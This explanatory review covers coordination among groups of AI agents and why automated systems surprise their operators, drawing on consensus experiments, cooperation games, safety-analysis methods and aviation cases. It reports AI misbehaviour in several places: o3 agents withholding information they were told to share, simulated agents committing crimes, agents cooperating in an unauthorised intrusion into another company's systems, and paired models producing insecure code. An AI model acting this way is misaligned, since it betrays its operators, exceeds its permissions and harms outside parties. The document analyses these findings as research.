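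For most models β also fell as the group grew, so each of these models had a limit beyond which agreement became extremely unlikely. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. When a group of 150 Llama agents failed to agree, the researchers split it by opinion and ran each part separately. The parts kept splitting until they were small enough to agree.

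Models that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning generally had higher limits. All ten models date from 2023 and 2024, so the limits of current models may be much higher. The estimate for GPT-4 Turbo is less certain than it looks, because the researchers timed only one group of 1,000. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that every model followed the same mathematical law, but the earlier version of the paper makes an exception for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities.

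The title's comparison with human groups is weak. It relies on Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain, whereas these agents only read a list. As Öz points out, real cooperation would also require them to divide up work, understand what others know and resist a wrong majority. De Marzo agreed that the study shows only "a basic ingredient". The result also depends on the options being meaningless. When the researchers offered "yes" and "no" instead, the models were so biased towards "yes" that the formula no longer fitted.

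Copying the majority is useful when any choice will do, such as which of two identical file formats to use, but it can entrench a mistake. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release on the study, mentions a follow-up in which groups of agents unanimously made wrong decisions. Such agreement would mislead an operator who treated it as independent confirmation. Other researchers have simulated far larger populations, up to hundreds of thousands of agents according to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026).

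### When help costs nothing

In both convention experiments, the agents only had to choose the same thing. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave agents work that required each other's help. Ten agents start with different parts of a set of 100 pieces of information, and each always has two tasks that need four particular pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send copies of its own and submit finished tasks, all without limit. Sending is free, and the sender keeps the piece. An agent earns money only from the tasks it submits itself, but its instructions tell it to cooperate and maximise the whole group's revenue.

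The best strategy is simply to ask for everything you need, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A program that did this completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Yadav and colleagues compared eight models with this maximum, running each in groups of ten copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of it, but OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, well below the smaller o3-mini's 50%.

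A low score could mean that agents were unwilling to help or that they were bad at the task. To tell these apart, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent every necessary request, and the agents decided whether to answer. In the other, the system truthfully answered every request, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table shows the results as percentages of the ceiling.

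| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered requests well but did the rest of the task poorly. The o3 agents, by contrast, did almost perfectly once they no longer had to answer requests, so they clearly understood how to ask and submit. Their written reasoning also points to deliberate withholding. A search found phrases about withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first in 39% of o3's reasoning passages and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the game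 had no bargaining. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this is miscoordination because the agents had the same goal, even though they behaved as if they were in conflict.

The evidence of unwillingness is weaker for o3-mini. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the system made the requests automatically, a change that should have made the game easier. Its agents still answered about three quarters of the requests and almost never mentioned withholding in their reasoning. They also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had all the pieces, down from 95%. The many automatic requests may have distracted them from their own work, in which case this version of the game does not measure willingness alone.

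Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. The first added the best strategy to the instructions, which doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83% and DeepSeek-R1's by 78%. The second paid the sender a bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece shared, which nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the ceiling. The third hid the other agents' earnings, public messages and an agent's own earlier reasoning. This more than doubled the very low output of GPT-4.1-mini but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%, perhaps because its agents had used the public information to coordinate.

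The researchers recommend explicit strategies for models that lack competence and bonuses for those that lack willingness. Their results only partly support this advice. The bonus worked better than the explicit strategy only for o3. Even GPT-5-mini, which looked unwilling by their own test, gained more from the strategy, which makes sense because the strategy also told agents to send whatever others requested. An operator could reasonably try clearer instructions first, whatever the cause of the problem.

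General capability had almost no correlation with performance across the eight models (0.16), but that is too few models to rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction. The safer conclusion is that a capable model can still cooperate poorly. This is consistent with De Marzo's study, in which more capable models coordinated better, because copying a majority does not require helping anyone. When teams grew to 20 agents, every model submitted a smaller share of the tasks it could have finished, and DeepSeek-R1's team completed no more tasks than a team of ten.

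### Simulated worlds

A fixed game of twenty rounds leaves little room for behaviour the experimenters did not anticipate, so some researchers put agents in simulated worlds with fewer rules. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gives an early example. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a small simulated town whose inhabitants had homes, jobs and friends. The researchers gave one inhabitant the idea of a Valentine's Day party, and the inhabitants organised it. The researchers did not script the invitations or tell the others to come.

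A much larger project, Emergence World, attracted attention in September 2026. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* describes it as a platform built by the AI company Emergence, where agents based on common language models interact in more than 40 virtual environments. The agents compete for and share resources, and receive live news and weather from the internet. Runs last for weeks or months, whereas most tests of agents last hours or days. Some agents went on crime sprees, which the developers think happened because the agents had enough time to develop distinct personalities. The developers compare ordinary tests to exams, which reveal little about how people behave elsewhere.

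Long runs are useful because some behaviour takes time to appear. Even in the naming game, Llama 3.1's preference for M appeared only after an agent had played two rounds. But a long run ending in crime does not show that its length caused the crime. Testing that would require comparing it with shorter runs in the same world, or with long runs in which the agents' memories were regularly erased. Live news makes such comparisons harder, because no two runs include the same events.

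It is also uncertain how much a simulated crime reveals about an agent that handles a company's invoices. The simulated crime has no real victim, and a model that has learned from novels and games may respond to an invented town as it would to a story. A company's agent has different permissions and tasks, and people usually check its work. Hammond and colleagues had already called for both more open-ended simulations and studies of how well they match real deployments. Flint Ashery and colleagues urge similar caution about using agents as stand-ins for human societies, because some of the biases they found may be peculiar to language models. For now, simulations are more useful for identifying behaviours to look for than for estimating how often those behaviours will occur.

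### Cooperation that nobody planned

Real deployments have produced surprises too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately came to cooperate over several days in an unauthorised intrusion into another company's systems. Some of these agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group, according to i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026).

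Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, suggested three possible explanations to the broadcaster. Developers train models to be agreeable, which may make them easy for other agents to persuade. Models also learn from human writing, which is full of cooperation and sacrifice. Finally, some developers train agents together and reward them for the group's result, so an agent may learn to accept a loss for itself if the group gains. To test the last explanation, a developer could train two versions of a model, one with group rewards and one without, and compare them on the same harmless task.

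The incident looks like the reverse of Yadav's experiment, in which agents instructed to cooperate held back information. The two findings are compatible because they concern different models in different situations. Together they suggest that instructions alone are a poor guide to whether agents will cooperate. The incident is close to what Hammond and colleagues call collusion, though their definition refers to agents that are supposed to compete, and the agents in the incident were only supposed to work alone.

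### Emergence or shared training

If 24 copies of one model all choose the letter A in the first round, they agree without having influenced each other. Researchers therefore need a way to tell whether a group's behaviour comes from interaction or from shared training and prompts. Hammond and colleagues treat these as separate sources of risk. One of their seven risk factors is "emergent agency", in which harmless systems combine to produce goals or capabilities that none of them had alone. They discuss similarity between agents under another factor, network effects, because similar agents tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Using a mixture of models may reduce shared mistakes but could make new combinations of abilities more likely.

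Hammond and colleagues give an example, from work by Jones and others, of two AI models doing together what neither could do reliably alone. A capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few safeguards each succeeded less than 3% of the time at producing insecure computer code. The pair succeeded 43% of the time, though this ability did not arise spontaneously, because the researchers had divided the work between them.

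For less obvious cases, Riedl developed a statistical test for synergy, which is information that several agents provide together but none provides separately. Suppose two agents independently pick heads or tails at random, and we want to know whether their picks match. Knowing one pick leaves the odds at fifty-fifty, but knowing both settles the question. If the agents are instead copies that always pick the same side, and we want to know which side, their picks are redundant because either one gives the whole answer.

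One of Riedl's measures compares the group with its members:

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X now; V next)

V is a signal that describes the whole group, X is the behaviour of one agent, and Σ means a sum over all the agents. I is mutual information, which *Mutual Information Surprise* used to track a machine's learning. A positive S means the group's present state predicts its next state better than the agents' separate contributions would. If the match or mismatch in the first example carries over to the next round, S is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. For the two copies, if their shared pick carries over, S is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. Because the formula subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it, a group can score below zero even if it has some synergy.

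Riedl applied the test to a guessing game. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the total must equal a hidden target. They cannot see each other's guesses and do not know how many agents there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react the same way, the total swings back and forth, because it rises by 50 when each agent adds 5. So to succeed, some agents must adjust more than others.

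The main experiment tested 200 groups of agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on each of three prompts. The first prompt contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent a personality and a life history, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Riedl compared the groups' scores with those from data scrambled in two ways. One method mixed up which agent had made which guess. The other shifted the agents' guesses in time, which preserved each agent's habits but broke its connection with the others. If the real groups score no higher than the scrambled ones, there is no evidence of synergy between the agents.

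With all three prompts, the groups scored higher on average than chance would explain. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and about 5% would pass by chance. The evidence therefore comes from small effects in the same direction across many groups, and the test could not reliably identify an individual group as emergent. The third prompt also made the agents' choices more informative about the group's next result, but it did not significantly raise the success rate. Groups did better when they combined synergy with redundancy, which Riedl interprets as agents taking different roles in pursuit of a shared aim.

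Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Three gave broadly similar results, but the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to stop the swings. The study covers only one game, and much of its analysis is of pairs of agents, so it could miss synergy that requires three or more.

These results suggest that a group's behaviour can be both emergent and shaped by prompting. The ten agents in the first condition shared a model and a prompt but still showed synergy, because random variation in their answers made them behave differently. The other prompts changed how the agents coordinated. Training and prompts determine how each agent responds, but interaction can still produce a result not found in any single agent.

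Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that a group's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. Perfectly synchronised agents fail this standard because they are redundant. A group in which everyone has settled on M would therefore not count, although nobody designed M into any agent and most people would call the convention emergent. The process that led to M might still count. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that their theory does not determine what to treat as the parts, the outcome or the timescale, so two researchers could test the same group and disagree.

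In De Marzo's experiment, the researchers could measure how one agent responds to a given majority and calculate from this whether a large group would agree. This is close to what philosophers call weak emergence, and it explains the agreement without a test for synergy. The unplanned cooperation of 2026 is harder to explain. Agents that take on different roles are good candidates for synergy, but Riedl needed hundreds of comparable groups to detect synergy in a guessing game, and an incident provides only one group.

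## How far such behaviour can be predicted in advance

Investigators could study the unplanned cooperation of 2026 only after it had happened, but engineers would rather find surprises before a system goes into use. Most of the arguments that engineers can never find every surprise in advance rule out less than they seem to.

### Combinations and small differences

The simplest limit on prediction is the number of combinations to test. If ten systems have five modes each, and any mode of one can occur with any mode of another, together they have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Testing one combination per second continuously would take 113 days. Twenty such systems have 5²⁰ combinations, about 95 trillion, which would take three million years to test at the same rate.

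Operators add to the number of possible combinations. *Stressing Safety Assessment Methods by Higher Levels of Automation*, a 2022 review from Swedish air traffic control by Meyer, Bjursten Carlsson and colleagues, points out that the states of the automation combine with the operator's understanding of them. If the operator may believe, rightly or wrongly, that each of the ten systems is in any of its five modes, then each system has 25 pairings of actual and believed mode, and the ten together have about 95 trillion combinations. Most of these will never occur, but nobody knows which ones will.

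The argument assumes that somebody must try each combination separately, which is often unnecessary. Rushby had only seven reachable states to check when he searched the repaired autopilot for mode confusions. In 1990 Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke and colleagues published a way to check more than 10²⁰ states by describing large sets of them with a single formula. Testers can also aim to cover only every pairing of one system's mode with another's. The ten systems have 1,125 such pairings and each test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough. Such tests could still miss a failure that requires three particular modes at once, or a particular order of events, as the AWS race did. The number of combinations is a greater obstacle with AI agents because their behaviour also depends on what is in their memory, as in the naming game.

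Even a complete list of states would not be enough to predict behaviour if tiny differences between them matter. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from a printout that gave one value as 0.506 instead of 0.506127, and the new forecast soon looked nothing like the old one. When an error doubles at regular intervals, better measurement helps little. If it doubles every minute, an instrument 1,000 times as accurate extends a useful forecast by only about ten minutes, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

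Engineers can often design a system that shrinks differences instead of amplifying them. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) gives the example of a display that turns green when a measurement is above 50% and red otherwise. Near 50%, even a slight fluctuation makes it flicker. The remedy is hysteresis, where the switching point depends on the current state. The display could turn green at 55%, for instance, and go back to red only below 45%. But the engineers have to know where the sensitive point is. In the altitude case, a tenth of a second determined whether the captain's adjustment was harmless, and the autopilot's designers had not treated that moment as critical.

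### Rice's theorem and weak emergence

A program's behaviour follows from its code, but no general method can work it out for every program. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever send the command "dive". If such a checker existed, it could also be used to tell whether any given program, Q, eventually finishes. A new program could run Q with its outputs blocked and then send "dive", so it would send the command if and only if Q finishes. Checking the new program would therefore show whether Q finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

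Rice's theorem applies to a single procedure that must give a correct yes or no for every possible program, with no limit on memory. Engineers checking an autopilot have only one program to assess. They can write it in a restricted style that makes proofs easier, and they can use a tool that sometimes answers "don't know" and reject any design that gets this answer. The theorem therefore does not show that any particular autopilot is unpredictable. It is a bigger obstacle to predicting an AI agent that writes and runs its own code, because that code could be almost anything, although a developer can still limit how long the code runs and what it can access.

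Some behaviour can be worked out from the rules only by following them step by step. In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau called this weak emergence. The usual example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five live cells takes 1,103 steps to settle down, and the way to find that number is to run the game.

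By this standard, the book's $23 million price was not weakly emergent, because a formula gives the price after any number of rounds without calculating the rounds in between. Agreement among AI agents is a mixed case, because De Marzo's majority force predicts whether a group is likely to agree, but when the group starts evenly divided, the only way to find out which option wins is to run the system.

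It can be hard to prove that no shortcut exists, since someone may find one later. For the Game of Life, there is a general proof. People have built working computers out of its patterns, so Turing's result applies to them, and no method can tell for every pattern whether it will settle down.

Developers can still predict weakly emergent behaviour by running a system thousands of times in a simulator before anyone depends on it. How useful these predictions are depends on how closely the simulated world matches the real one.

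### Situations nobody listed

The real world keeps changing after a simulation is finished. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives five reasons why an autonomous system will always meet situations its developers did not prepare for. People invent new objects after the system is built. Developers leave out unlikely events to save time and money. Customers use the system in places the developers do not know. There are too many possible combinations of events to analyse, and attackers look for the cases that nobody considered.

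For self-driving cars, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* adds that rare events may each be negligible but together too numerous to ignore. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of strange event, and a car meets each kind once in ten billion miles on average. It will meet some strange event every 100,000 miles on average. A test fleet that drives ten million miles will meet about 100, nearly all of different kinds. If the developers fix every one, about 99.9% of the kinds remain. These numbers are invented, and real events are not equally rare, but the example shows why long testing may barely reduce this part of the risk.

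Rare events can affect many machines at once. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, asks what happens when all the traffic lights in a city fail. If 98% of 1,000 robotaxis cope, 20 are still in trouble at the same moment. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, whereas human drivers' mistakes vary more.

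Marron and colleagues leave open the possibility that machines can cope with these situations, because people also handle events they never expected. Their paper opens with a picture of drivers in Japan in 2011 who made U-turns when they saw a tsunami coming. A machine could follow similarly general rules, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". It could also investigate, as when a delivery robot blocked by an unknown object nudges the object to find out whether it is just an empty box.

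Having a machine slow down when it does not understand its situation is a good answer to the claim that a developer must list every situation in advance, but it is less convincing as a guarantee. The machine must recognise that it does not understand, which MCAS could not do when it received a false sensor reading, and slowing down is the wrong response on a railway crossing. Marron and colleagues compiled their principles from discussions with scientists and professionals and a student workshop, and did not test them on a working system.

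### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He classified systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling leaves little slack in which to stop a failure. He called accidents in systems with both features "normal" because they result from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent.

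His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) retells it from his account. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut down two pumps that supplied cooling water. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a necessary valve closed, and a repair tag covered its indicator light. The reactor shut down automatically, but its core was still producing heat, and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and its indicator light failed to show the problem. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes, in a control room with about 2,000 alarms. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

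Any one of these failures was preventable. Perrow argued that nobody could have anticipated the combination, and that extra safety devices would add interactions of their own. He also thought that no organisation could both give operators the freedom to improvise, which complex interactions require, and impose the strict central procedures that tight coupling requires.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, applied Perrow's theory to AI in 2018. He argued that even narrow AI applications often belong to opaque, tightly coupled networks in competitive settings, where errors can spread before anyone detects them. Scharre applied it to autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets on their own. He focuses on how much damage a weapon can do before a person can correct it. A malfunctioning Harpy, a flying munition that hunts for radars and destroys itself when it strikes, can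 hit at most one wrong target. A reusable drone could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, and a whole fleet with the same flaw could fail together. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion and warns of feedback loops that operators can only infer. It also relies on Perrow, and Scharre took part in the expert meeting behind it, so it is not independent support.

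Researchers on high-reliability organisations disputed that such accidents are inevitable. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, which had far fewer serious accidents than their hazards would suggest. Staff in these organisations trained constantly, reported small errors and checked each other's work. The organisations also seemed to escape Perrow's dilemma. On a carrier, officers normally follow a strict hierarchy, but in an emergency, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

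Meyer and colleagues report that air traffic control contributed to no fatal accidents in the countries of the European aviation safety agency over ten years. But they describe its automation as limited, mostly supplying information to human controllers, so the record is weak evidence about a system in which machines make the decisions. A good record can also owe something to luck, as the political scientist Scott Sagan concluded in 1993 after examining the safety of US nuclear weapons. No nuclear warhead had detonated by accident, but he found a series of near misses.

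An accident can be inevitable and still be rare. If a system has one chance in 10,000 of a serious accident each year, an accident is certain in the long run, but the chance of one within a century is about 1%. With 1,000 independent copies of the system, the chance of at least one accident in a single year is 9.5%. A government deciding whether to allow a technology needs to know the accident rate, which Perrow's theory does not give. Scharre makes the more useful point that engineers often cannot estimate this rate accurately for complex systems. Research on high-reliability organisations shows that good practice can lower the rate a great deal, at least where people have years to learn how a system behaves, which they do not have when developers replace an AI model every few months.

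### Doyle's catch

A successful demonstration can give false reassurance about these worries. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, observed that simulation and rapid prototyping had made it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything" if the conditions are idealised enough. In a 2016 article, Woods named the problem after John Doyle, a control engineer. Woods's version, quoted in the encyclopaedia entry *Doyle's catch*, adds that a system needs enough robustness to close the gap between the demonstration and "the real thing".

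Alderson and Doyle call a property of a system robust if it stays the same under a stated set of disturbances. A drone that holds its course in light wind has shown robustness only to light wind. Alderson and Doyle also argue that a system needs only a small part of its complexity to function under ideal conditions, and that most of the rest exists to cope with variation. A demonstration under ideal conditions can therefore succeed before anyone has built the parts that cope with variation, which are the difficult ones.

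On the Ariane 5 rocket's first flight, a software error crashed the main flight computer, and control passed to the backup. The backup ran the same software and had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. The faulty code was left over from Ariane 4 and had no use in that phase of the flight. The backup protected the rocket against hardware failures but not against errors in the software both computers ran.

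Woods (2022) argues in *Resilience is a Verb* that a system can be reliable and still brittle, meaning that it works nearly all the time but collapses suddenly when events go beyond its limits. In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods complains that people have played this down since the 1980s because they expect the next technical advance to solve it. Technical advances have greatly widened the range of conditions that machines can handle, but that range still has limits, and a demonstration well within them gives no information about what happens at them. A demonstration is better evidence when outsiders, rather than the developers, choose the conditions.

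### Predictable bounds

Engineers may still be able to make some predictions despite these arguments. A machine can be unpredictable in detail and still stay within known bounds. Similarly, nobody can forecast the temperature in London on a particular day next year, but it will not be 60 °C. Safety often depends on the bounds rather than the details.

Consider a robot whose planning software is too complicated to predict, working in a fenced yard. A simple separate device limits its speed to 2 metres per second and applies the brakes when it comes within 2.5 metres of the fence. The distance it needs to stop is:

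d = vt + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the rate of braking. With a delay of half a second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1 + 1 = 2 metres to stop. If it starts far enough inside the yard, it can never reach the fence, whatever route the software chooses, and proving this requires no knowledge of the software.

A verified design guarantees a result only if its assumptions hold. For a robot that must stop before a fence, these are assumptions about the brakes, the speed limit and the sensor that measures the distance. On wet ground that halves the braking rate, the robot needs 3 metres to stop and hits the fence. The Fukushima nuclear plant had flood walls 30 feet high, but the tsunami waves in 2011 were more than 40 feet high. As Scharre recounts, they disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators.

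Restricting where a machine works makes it easier to keep the assumptions behind predictions of its behaviour true. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a maintenance robot for solar farms that operates inside a fence and has little contact with people. The paper calls such restrictions deliberate and appropriate choices that make a system safe enough to certify, but warns against mistaking them for success in an open setting. A household robot has to deal with children, pets and visitors, so its developers cannot restrict it in the same way.

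Bounds on single machines may not limit a group, so a bound has to cover what the machines can do together. Both booksellers could have obeyed a rule against raising a price by more than 30% a day, and the book would still have reached $23 million. A fixed maximum price would have prevented this. Similarly, a developer can deny one AI agent access to a bank account, but that agent could still persuade another agent that has access to use it.

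### Safety analysis at the design stage

Engineers have to think of what could go wrong before they can choose useful bounds. Meyer and colleagues examined whether established safety assessment methods help engineers think of automation surprises. They concluded that 15 of 17 methods give no explicit help, although their article describes only 16 methods individually.

Most of the methods start from a failure that an analyst can name. In *failure mode and effects analysis*, which dates from 1949, analysts go through the components one by one and work out how each could fail and what would follow. In *fault tree analysis*, they start from a harmful event and work back to its causes. They can use an automation surprise as the starting event, but only if they have already thought of it themselves.

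Meyer and colleagues give two reasons why surprises fit these methods badly. The methods treat an event as either happening or not, but an operator's understanding can drift from the facts gradually, without any visible action. They also arrange events in causal chains, but in a remote control tower, where controllers watch an airport on screens, the effect of a blank screen depends on how many aircraft are moving, what the controller has already told them, and how well the controller remembers where they are.

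The two exceptions are *human reliability analysis*, which provides classes of human error, and *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed. Analysts using STPA describe the operator and the automation as a loop of commands and feedback, then look for ways a command could be dangerous even if no part has failed. For the captain who climbed through 5,000 feet, they would look for times when adjusting the climb could be unsafe, one of which is during capture. The case for human reliability analysis is weaker, since Meyer and colleagues say elsewhere that it does not explicitly address automation surprise. Their review is also preliminary. It compares descriptions of the methods rather than the results of using them, and an experienced team may find surprises with a method whose description does not mention them.

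Larwood and colleagues, engineers at the British company Synoptix, designed a method specifically for teams of people and AI systems. The analyst draws the activities of both, marks every point where one passes something to the other, and applies a general list of possible failures to each point. The analyst then makes these failures specific to the job and traces their causes and effects through the drawing. The list covers the machine's output, including whether it varies when the input stays the same and whether it deteriorates gradually in unfamiliar conditions. It also covers the person, who may ignore the output or use it in a way the designer did not intend.

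One example is an invented AI system that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. It is loosely based on an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to give an aircraft with a fuel emergency an earlier landing. The analyst starts at the point where the controller reads the recommendation, which may keep changing or take too long to understand. A controller who cannot follow it may start to ignore the system or, under pressure, accept its advice blindly. The analyst then works backwards to two possible causes, which are data from outside the conditions the system was built for and a landing order that changes with every small change in the input.

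These problems are believable, and it is far better to find them on paper than in a control tower. But Larwood and colleagues report no test of whether their method finds more problems than an experienced engineer would without it. They say that their list is not exhaustive and that how to validate the limits of a system's intended conditions is still an open question. The drawing also contains only the connections the analyst knows about, so it would not have revealed a hidden dependency like the one between Redshift customers in Europe and a system in Virginia.

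Marron and colleagues suggest ways for analysts to imagine a wider range of situations. Developers of a car meant for quiet suburbs could imagine it in a crowded medieval alley, then ask which of the problems there might also occur in the suburbs. They could also challenge colleagues to make the system fail, or find where a simulation is too orderly and add disruptions such as a street juggler or a drunken brawl.

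Meyer and colleagues propose testing new automation with controllers in a realistic simulator before it goes into service. This can reveal misunderstandings that no analyst thought of, because the controllers bring their own expectations. It works best for sudden automation failures, which experimenters know how to stage. Meyer and colleagues see a circular problem with subtler surprises, because researchers need a good theory of surprise to design the experiments and data from such experiments to build the theory.

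## How people notice a surprise and recover from it

No safety analysis finds every surprise, so the people working with a machine must handle the rest as they happen. They need to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and act in time. The crew of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 did not notice their falling airspeed until the stall warning. The Lion Air pilots had warnings from liftoff but never worked out the cause.

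### From the first odd cue to recovery

Sensemaking means fitting observations into an explanation and replacing the explanation when it stops fitting. Rankin and colleagues, who interviewed airline pilots about surprises, call the current explanation a "frame". A few striking cues suggest a frame, which people then use to look for more cues. In their example, a farmer, a sailor and a meteorologist watch the same weather but look for different signs because they have different goals and training. No pilot completely understands every system in a modern airliner, and a frame only has to be plausible enough to act on.

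The first odd cue often fits what people already expect well enough to pass for normal. On flight 1951, for example, the engines went to idle just when the pilots wanted low power. People may also notice that something is odd and find a reason to dismiss it. Researchers use the term "fixation" for holding on to one narrow interpretation despite contradictory evidence. Fixation looks foolish afterwards, but cockpits produce many oddities that mean nothing, and a crew that investigated all of them would have little time to fly.

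People are surprised when the mismatch between what they expect and what the machine does becomes too large to dismiss. This may be long after the machine first did something unexpected, as in most of the American incident reports that Trippe and Mauro studied.

The person then needs a new explanation, and the first one to come to mind may be wrong. The captain who climbed through 5,000 feet wrongly decided that the altitude limit had not armed. Rankin and colleagues argue that experts are better at recognising the cue that contradicts their current explanation and finding a better explanation. Practice does not guarantee this skill. They cite a 2013 experiment by Casner and others, in which pilots quickly handled abnormal events in the usual training scenario but failed to recognise similar events in a different context and could not recall the right response.

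People can act before they have a full explanation. The crew on the night flight turned back without knowing why their autopilot kept disengaging. The two crews who had met flight 1951's altimeter fault earlier took over the engine power themselves. Actions also produce new evidence, so in practice people go through the sequence several times. Rankin and colleagues draw it as a loop in which events shape the frame, the frame shapes the crew's actions, and the actions lead to new events.

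Rankin and colleagues base this account on interviews of 50 to 90 minutes with 20 pilots. Fourteen of the pilots were instructors or examiners, and the average was 10,892 flight hours, so the group was unusually experienced. The researchers treat the stories as approximate and draw no statistics from them. The interviews help identify where recovery gets difficult, but people who remember an event as a story may make their reasoning sound more orderly than it was.

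### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reflex. A sudden, intense stimulus such as a loud bang makes a person blink and tense the neck and shoulders within a fraction of a second, before they can think about the cause. Surprise depends on expectations, so either can occur without the other. Someone watching a friend burst a balloon may flinch even though they expected the bang. A pilot who discovers that the autopilot silently changed mode two minutes ago is surprised but not startled, because there was no sudden, intense stimulus.

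*Startle Effect Management*, a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for the European Aviation Safety Agency, deals with reactions strong enough to affect safety. Most surprises, such as a controller's request for a slightly different approach speed, are too mild for that. At a minimum, a strong reaction distracts the crew. At worst, pilots abandon procedures they know well and do the first thing that comes to mind, which is especially dangerous when their first explanation is wrong.

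NLR and the Dutch airline KLM developed a simple technique for pilots to use after an unexpected event, and tested it in 2016 with 40 KLM pilots in Boeing 737 and 747 simulators. Pilots who used the technique were better at collecting information after the event, though this is only a step towards recovery. Classroom teaching combined with coaching in the simulator worked better than classroom teaching alone, and NLR thought that pilots would need to repeat the training for the effect to last. The results are encouraging, but the pilots were volunteers, the study scored their behaviour with KLM's own system, and pilots in a training simulator expect something to go wrong.

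### Complacency or sensemaking

Researchers disagree about why people miss the early cues. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), trace the problem to attention. Their review found that complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. An operator who trusts the automation too much checks it less, and gradually learns to be careless if nothing contradicts that trust. In a related problem, automation bias, the operator relies on the machine's advice instead of looking at the evidence. In both cases, the operator loses track of the situation and is surprised when the machine goes wrong.

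Their model measures operators against an assumed best way to divide attention, so the remedy is to make operators more resistant to complacency. Rankin and colleagues start from the setting, where cues are ambiguous, goals conflict and nobody knows the automation completely. In their account, a pilot can look for information diligently and still miss a cue because the current frame directs the search elsewhere. They want crews to practise with ambiguous and contradictory information. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues later extended the loop in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* to describe the crew and the automation as one joint activity.

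Flight 1951 fits both accounts. Three pilots missed the falling airspeed while the crew worked through the landing checklist, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's description of tasks competing for attention. But the engines also behaved as the crew expected, so the crew had a reasonable frame and little cause to question it. Eye-tracking does not easily separate the models either, because several studies have found that people can look straight at an indication without taking it in. De Boer and Dekker concede in *Models of Automation Surprise* that both models can accommodate this finding.

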